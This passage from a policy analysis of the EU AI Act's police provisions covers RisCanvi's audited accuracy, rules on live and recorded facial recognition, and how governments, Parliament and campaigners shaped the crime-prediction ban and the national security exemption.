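This defence works for someone who is before a court or serving a sentence, but it is much weaker for someone who finished a sentence 20 years ago. If a police force scored every former offender in a city to decide whom to watch, the old convictions would be real and verifiable, and the Commission's reasoning would offer no clear ground for applying the ban. The objection therefore succeeds for former offenders. Requiring a current suspicion, prosecution or sentence would close most of the gap, and recital 42's reference to reasonable suspicion supports such a limit.

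### RisCanvi

RisCanvi, which Catalonia introduced in its prisons in 2009, is an example of the kind of score item (d) describes. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff use it for decisions on short leave, transfers between prisons and parole. They interview each prisoner about every six months and enter their findings into the program. A screening version uses ten risk factors. Staff use a full version with 43 factors for violent offenders and for prisoners whom the screening rates as high-risk. The full version gives a low, medium or high rating.

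The program makes separate predictions for violent reoffending, reoffending in general, self-harm, violence inside prison and breaches of leave or sentence conditions. It also uses age, gender and nationality. Recital 42 lists nationality as an example of a personal characteristic, but the Commission considers that using it here does not trigger the ban, because the conviction provides the factual basis.

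Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit with access to official data, tested how well the scores matched what happened. For reoffending, it used records of people released in 2015, whom researchers followed until 2020. The full version had an AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended violently has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the current cut-offs, the program rated 9.93% of those who did not reoffend violently as high-risk, and did not give a high rating to 72.29% of those who did.

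If these percentages applied to 1,000 prisoners, 50 of whom went on to reoffend violently (close to the roughly 5% reoffending rate the auditors mention), the program would give a high rating to about 14 of those 50 and about 94 of the other 950. Roughly seven out of eight high ratings would be false alarms, and most of the prisoners who reoffended violently would not have received one. But the auditors counted medium ratings as misses, so the program looks somewhat better if staff also take precautions with prisoners rated medium.

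The auditors found that no cut-off would perform well on every measure, and that the current ones produce fewer false alarms but miss more reoffenders. RisCanvi's designer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, also says officials can adjust the scoring to release more people or fewer (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). So a prisoner's rating depends partly on a policy choice about which error is worse. Staff can overrule the rating, but a Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that staff ratings match the program's in at least 95% of cases.

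Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, though the screening version made more errors when predicting whether foreigners would reoffend. The auditors also found that the software had no documentation and depended entirely on one consultant at an outside supplier. The high-risk rules would address this by requiring technical documentation.

As with VioGén, those rules apply only if the program counts as AI, which is uncertain. AlgorithmWatch reports that RisCanvi uses no machine learning, but Dribia Data Research describes a mixture of weighted sums and logistic regression. Logistic regression is a statistical method that normally derives its weights from past cases. The auditors recommended replacing the program with a machine-learning model. Their test model had the same rate of false alarms as RisCanvi but gave a high rating to about 10 to 20 percentage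 points more of the people who reoffended or caused the other kinds of incident.

OxRec, a score for the risk of reoffending that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year, shows why testing matters after a tool enters service. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cite it when describing the opportunities of crime prediction. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec gave the wrong risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

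### Police data-analysis software

The largest dispute over item (e) concerns software that searches and combines many police databases at once, such as the products of the US company Palantir. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, argues that such tools are already "regelmäßig" (in German legal writing, usually "as a rule") high-risk AI under the Act.

Two passages in the European Commission's draft, however, support a narrower reading of point 6. One lists extracting and linking data among the tasks that fall outside point 6 because they do not evaluate evidence. The other excludes crime-linkage systems from item (e). These systems compare crime reports by time, place, method and suspect descriptions to find series of crimes by the same offender. They can also forecast further offences, provided the forecast does not concern a particular individual.

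The conclusion after "thus" does not follow, because a tool that does not evaluate evidence falls outside item (c) but may still profile people under item (e). The Commission recognises this elsewhere in the draft, where it warns that software for sorting child abuse images may fall under another item. The exclusion of crime-linkage systems is easier to defend, because they link crimes to each other without singling anyone out.

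Data-analysis software can be classified by what it gives the officer. A program that retrieves every file mentioning a suspect's name gathers information without evaluating anyone. If it ranks the suspect's contacts by how likely they are to belong to a gang, it profiles them, so item (e) applies and the filter cannot exempt the system. A platform sold for both purposes is high-risk because one of its intended uses is on the list. Pfeffer's view is therefore better for platforms that suggest persons of interest, while the Commission's exclusion suits plain search and linking tools.

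### Live facial recognition

Real-time remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance as a camera films them, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Article 5(1)(h) bans its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. It does not ban selling the technology. The police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three aims in *Article 5* of the European Union's Act:

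- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime.

For the third aim, the offence must appear in Annex II of the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The European Union's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) includes terrorism, murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking, but not ordinary burglary or shoplifting.

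Even for these aims, the police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and within limits on time and place. They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

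The police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, even for an aim the Act permits, such as finding an abducted child. A member state may allow fewer aims than the Act does, or none at all.

Permitted live identification is high-risk under point 1(a) of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification in general, and not under point 6.

### Searching recorded footage

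The Act does not ban police from comparing faces in recorded footage with a database. These later searches are also high-risk under point 1(a), and Article 26(10) sets extra conditions for them. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must obtain authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They may request it before the search or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

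The police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Suppose a shop camera films a theft. The police could not use live recognition to find the thief, because shoplifting is not in Annex II. But they could run the recorded face through a database the next day without authorisation under the Act. If that gave them a name and they wanted to search railway station footage for the same person, they would need authorisation.

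Every later search must be linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. As with live use, police cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone. They must record each search in the case file and report annually to supervisory authorities, and member states may pass stricter laws. Recital 95 says that later searches must not become a way around the restrictions on live use. This is a risk because the Act doesn't specify how long police must wait before identification counts as a later search. It defines live use as identification "without a significant delay", and includes short delays so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few moments.

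The ban on live facial recognition already applies, but the high-risk duty in Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded footage, is postponed until December 2027. Until then, only data protection law and national law determine whether police need permission to search recorded footage for a face.

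## How did governments, Parliament and campaigners shape the text?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. On policing, Parliament wanted more bans than the Commission had proposed, while the governments wanted wider exceptions.

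### From seven police uses to five

The annexes to the Commission's proposal listed seven police uses of AI as high-risk. EU governments removed two of these in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The European Parliament removed three, but only because it wanted to ban most of what two of them covered.

| Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act |
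|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Risk of offending or becoming a victim | Kept | Deleted; offender risk moved to the bans | Split: victims in (a), offenders in (d) |
| (b) Polygraphs and emotion detection | Kept | Polygraphs only | Polygraphs in (b); emotion recognition in point 1 |
| (c) Deepfake detection | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| (d) Reliability of evidence | Kept | Kept | Item (c) |
| (e) Crime prediction | Kept | Moved to the bans | Merged into (d) |
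| (f) Profiling | Kept | Kept | Item (e) |
| (g) Crime analytics | Deleted | Kept | Deleted |

Crime analytics meant searching large, varied datasets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. The Council of the EU (2021) removed it from the high-risk list in its first compromise text, and Parliament failed to restore it. The item described much of what the disputed police data-analysis platforms do. A vendor can now argue that the legislators chose not to regulate searching and linking data as such, although profiling stayed on the list.

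Parliament and the Council both deleted deepfake detection from the list, but the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines include it under item (c), the evidence item, when police use it to check evidence. A vendor could object that the legislators deliberately removed detectors. The Council's note on its 2022 text gives no reason for the deletion, so the governments may have wanted to exempt detectors from the duties, or may have thought item (c) already covered them.

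The drafts also help explain why item (d) is unclear about tools that use only criminal records. Parliament's ban treated a person's record as one possible basis for a prediction. The Council's 2022 text covered systems used to predict offences from profiling "or to assess" traits and past criminal behaviour, which makes the assessment a separate use. The adopted item also uses the verb "assess", which supports reading it to classify a score based only on past crimes as high-risk, although a court would give drafts less weight than the final wording.

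For the items that remained, Parliament's main addition was a condition that other law must permit the use. Parliament applied this condition only to polygraphs, but the adopted Act applies it to all of point 6.

The idea behind the filter came from the governments, whose 2022 text exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version required a provider that claimed an exemption to notify the national supervisor, who then had three months to object. Under the adopted filter, the provider writes down its assessment and registers the system, but does not have to wait for a reply. Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in an internal paper quoted in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an article for the journalism group Investigate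 Europe. The criticism applies less to police tools than to most others, because the filter cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

### Three versions of the crime prediction ban

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's 2022 position banned crime prediction. Parliament introduced the ban in a package of amendments. It adopted the package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

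Negotiators left the police items until late. An October 2023 note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, sets them aside to be discussed with the bans. The decisive trilogue began on 6 December. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the talks reached the bans only at 6 a.m., after a night of negotiating.

The governments' demands at that meeting are public because *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, an article by Henning for the German news site netzpolitik.org, published the Council's leaked list of changes in full. The published text doesn't show which words the Council had crossed out, so it is a reliable guide to the final Act only where the official texts confirm it. For example, it prints the old polygraph item in full next to a note about deletion, but only the emotion-detection half was removed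 from point 6.

The Council's paper contains a crime prediction ban, which differs from both Parliament's and the adopted one:

- **Parliament, June 2023:** nobody may sell or use AI to assess people's risk of offending or reoffending, or to predict offences, based on profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban covered groups as well as individuals, and administrative offences as well as crimes.
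- **Council, December 2023:** nobody may use AI to place a person under criminal investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment.
- **Adopted Act:** nobody may sell or use AI to predict that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Suppose a police force scores every adult in a city and watches the 100 with the highest scores. Parliament's text would have banned this. The Council's text would probably have allowed it, because watching people is not opening a criminal investigation into them. Even if the force did open investigations, it could have avoided the Council's ban by having an officer properly assess each prediction first. Under the adopted Act, the force breaks the ban if it bases the scores only on personal characteristics, but this is less certain if it also uses criminal records.

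The adopted ban is closer to Parliament's in what it covers, since it applies both to making the prediction and to selling the software. Its limits resemble the Council's, because the word "solely" and the reference to objective, verifiable facts appear in the leaked paper but not in Parliament's ban.

Parliament's version had a serious drawback that its supporters rarely discuss. It made no exception for courts, prisons or probation services, so it would have banned RisCanvi, if that program counts as AI. It might also have banned VioGén, which predicts whether a violent man will attack again. Parliament also deleted the whole of the old item (a), so assessing who may become a victim would no longer have had its own entry on the high-risk list.

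Spain therefore had more at stake than most countries, and it held the Council's rotating presidency during the final months of the talks. Maggiore and colleagues obtained minutes from meetings of the member states' ambassadors, where the Council prepares its decisions. In October 2023 the Spanish ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland made similar arguments against a complete ban. In the statements the journalists quote, the governments say the tools are useful but give no evidence.

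### How the live facial recognition ban changed

The Commission's proposal already banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Police could use it to look for potential victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in offences on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. That list has 32 categories, including fraud and corruption.

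The governments widened these exceptions in 2022. They removed the word "imminent", added threats to health and critical infrastructure, and allowed searches for suspects in offences outside the list with a maximum sentence of at least five years. Parliament instead deleted every exception. It also removed the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so its text would have stopped shops and stadiums from using the technology too.

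Near the end of the negotiations, on 8 December 2023, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* reported that Parliament still wanted a ban on remote biometric identification, while the Council wanted more freedom for the police.

By then the governments had given up much of their 2022 text. The leaked paper restores the word "imminent", raises the minimum to four years and replaces the arrest warrant list with a list of 19 offences. The adopted Act lists 16, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. It also gives police 24 hours to request authorisation in an urgent case, instead of the 48 the Council had asked for. The Act is looser than the leaked paper in one respect, since it allows either a court or an independent administrative authority to approve a search.

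According to the ambassadors' minutes, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a wider scope in late November 2023, and Greece demanded that the ban exclude prisons and border zones. Greece largely succeeded, because recital 19 of the Act excludes prisons and border control from publicly accessible spaces.

Parliament wanted to ban searches of recorded footage unless a court had authorised them and they concerned a serious crime that had already happened. The Council wanted to treat them as high-risk and have users notify the authorities. The Act adopted the authorisation requirement but not the limit to serious crime. Henning wrote just after the deal that police could search for people suspected of serious crimes, but Article 26(10) refers simply to a criminal offence.

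### The fight over national security

The Commission had proposed to exempt only military systems from the Act. The governments added national security in their 2022 position. France was especially firm, and its ambassador said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Finland, backed France at a later meeting. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that Parliament lost the battle, which was among the toughest.

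The wording on national security kept changing until late. In the leaked paper, the Act leaves national security to the member states in general terms and exempts systems used "exclusively" for military or defence purposes. The summary of the deal that the Council and the European Parliament announced on 9 December 2023 makes the same distinction. The adopted Article 2(3) also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which gave France the clear exclusion it wanted. This explicit exemption seems to have returned during the drafting after the deal.

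A court may narrow the exemption. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that it conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice from 2020 and 2022. Those cases concerned telecoms companies that kept customer data on national security grounds. The court held that EU law still applied to the companies and that states must justify relying on national security.

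### The governments' reasons, and who supplied them

The governments' public case was mostly practical. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), the presidency argued that AI could make police work easier and contribute to investigations. The Council said its 2022 changes were needed for an "appropriate level of flexibility" and for the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. In the October 2023 note, the presidency added that police testing a new system in real conditions might be unable to ask for people's consent first. It proposed that police explain in their test plan why the test would not harm those people.

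France gave more specific reasons. In a document of 24 November 2023, it asked to keep the option of searching for someone by a sign of religious or political belief, such as a badge, "when that person is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk". Earlier that month, it had warned that companies might otherwise move to regions where fundamental rights played no role.

Confidentiality is a strong argument for secrecy in open investigations, where telling suspects about a search could defeat it. It is a weaker argument for hiding the register of high-risk systems, because a product's name does not reveal whom the police are investigating. Knowing the name might help some offenders avoid detection, but that hardly applies to a system that scores prisoners who already know the prison assesses them.

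Police forces also lobbied for these changes. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers from the member states set up. A document that the researchers obtained credits the board's lobbying with having "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on which systems count as high-risk and on publishing the systems that police use. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and governments had their own motives for the same changes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act*, for instance, traces exceptions from the transparency rules to a German request in 2022 for looser requirements in policing and migration.

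### What campaigners wanted and how they judged the result

Fair Trials first called for a ban on predictive policing in 2021, and campaigned for it with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and more than 50 other organisations. Parliament's vote in June 2023 gave the campaigners most of what they wanted. EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) reports that, before the last trilogue, 16 organisations urged the Council, which represents national governments, to regulate police, migration and national security uses effectively. In their letter, published by Amnesty International (2023), they warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" the worst forms of surveillance.

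After the deal, Fair Trials called the partial ban a "small victory" but much weaker than Parliament's. It said an earlier Council version would not have prohibited any of the systems then in use in Europe. That is a fair description of the Council's wording in the leaked paper, because few police forces would admit to investigating someone based on a prediction that no human had assessed. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Henning that the governments seemed to want to promote some of the most foolish systems imaginable. She also acknowledged that the compromise contained far more bans than the Commission's first draft, but said it had many loopholes.

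The Statewatch press release *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* is harsher. Chris Jones, Statewatch's director, calls the Act "riddled with loopholes" that make it hard for people to learn when the police use AI against them. The register's secrecy supports this complaint. But the press release is wrong to claim that high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities are totally exempt until at least 2031. Jones and Lanneau's own report describes an exemption until 2030 for the EU's large databases. For national police, the exemption covers only systems already in use, and it ends in August 2030.

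### Does an exception make a practice legal?

The Investigate Europe article also claims more than the adopted text supports in several places. It opens by saying governments would gain the power to use these technologies within days, in February 2025. The Act gave them no new power. Its first bans took effect that month, and it had restricted none of these practices before then.

The ban on predictive policing applies even with human oversight, unless the human assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Maggiore and colleagues leave out this condition when they write that the final text allows predictive policing as long as humans oversee it. The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, so a force that scans a protest to find people wanted for ordinary crimes remains bound by the Act. Maggiore and colleagues suggest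 more broadly that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on demonstrations. That could still happen if a government labels routine policing as national security and no court examines the label.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the journalists that the exemptions would have little effect in practice. He criticises how states use algorithms, but rejects the idea that "because there are exceptions then things are allowed", since national laws and constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less confident in those protections. She says oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people most affected often lack the means to complain or do not trust that anyone will take them seriously.

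Ekker is right that an exception in the Act removes one prohibition and leaves all the others in place. But a person can rely on the other prohibitions only after finding out that the police used the system, and the secrecy that the governments secured makes this harder.
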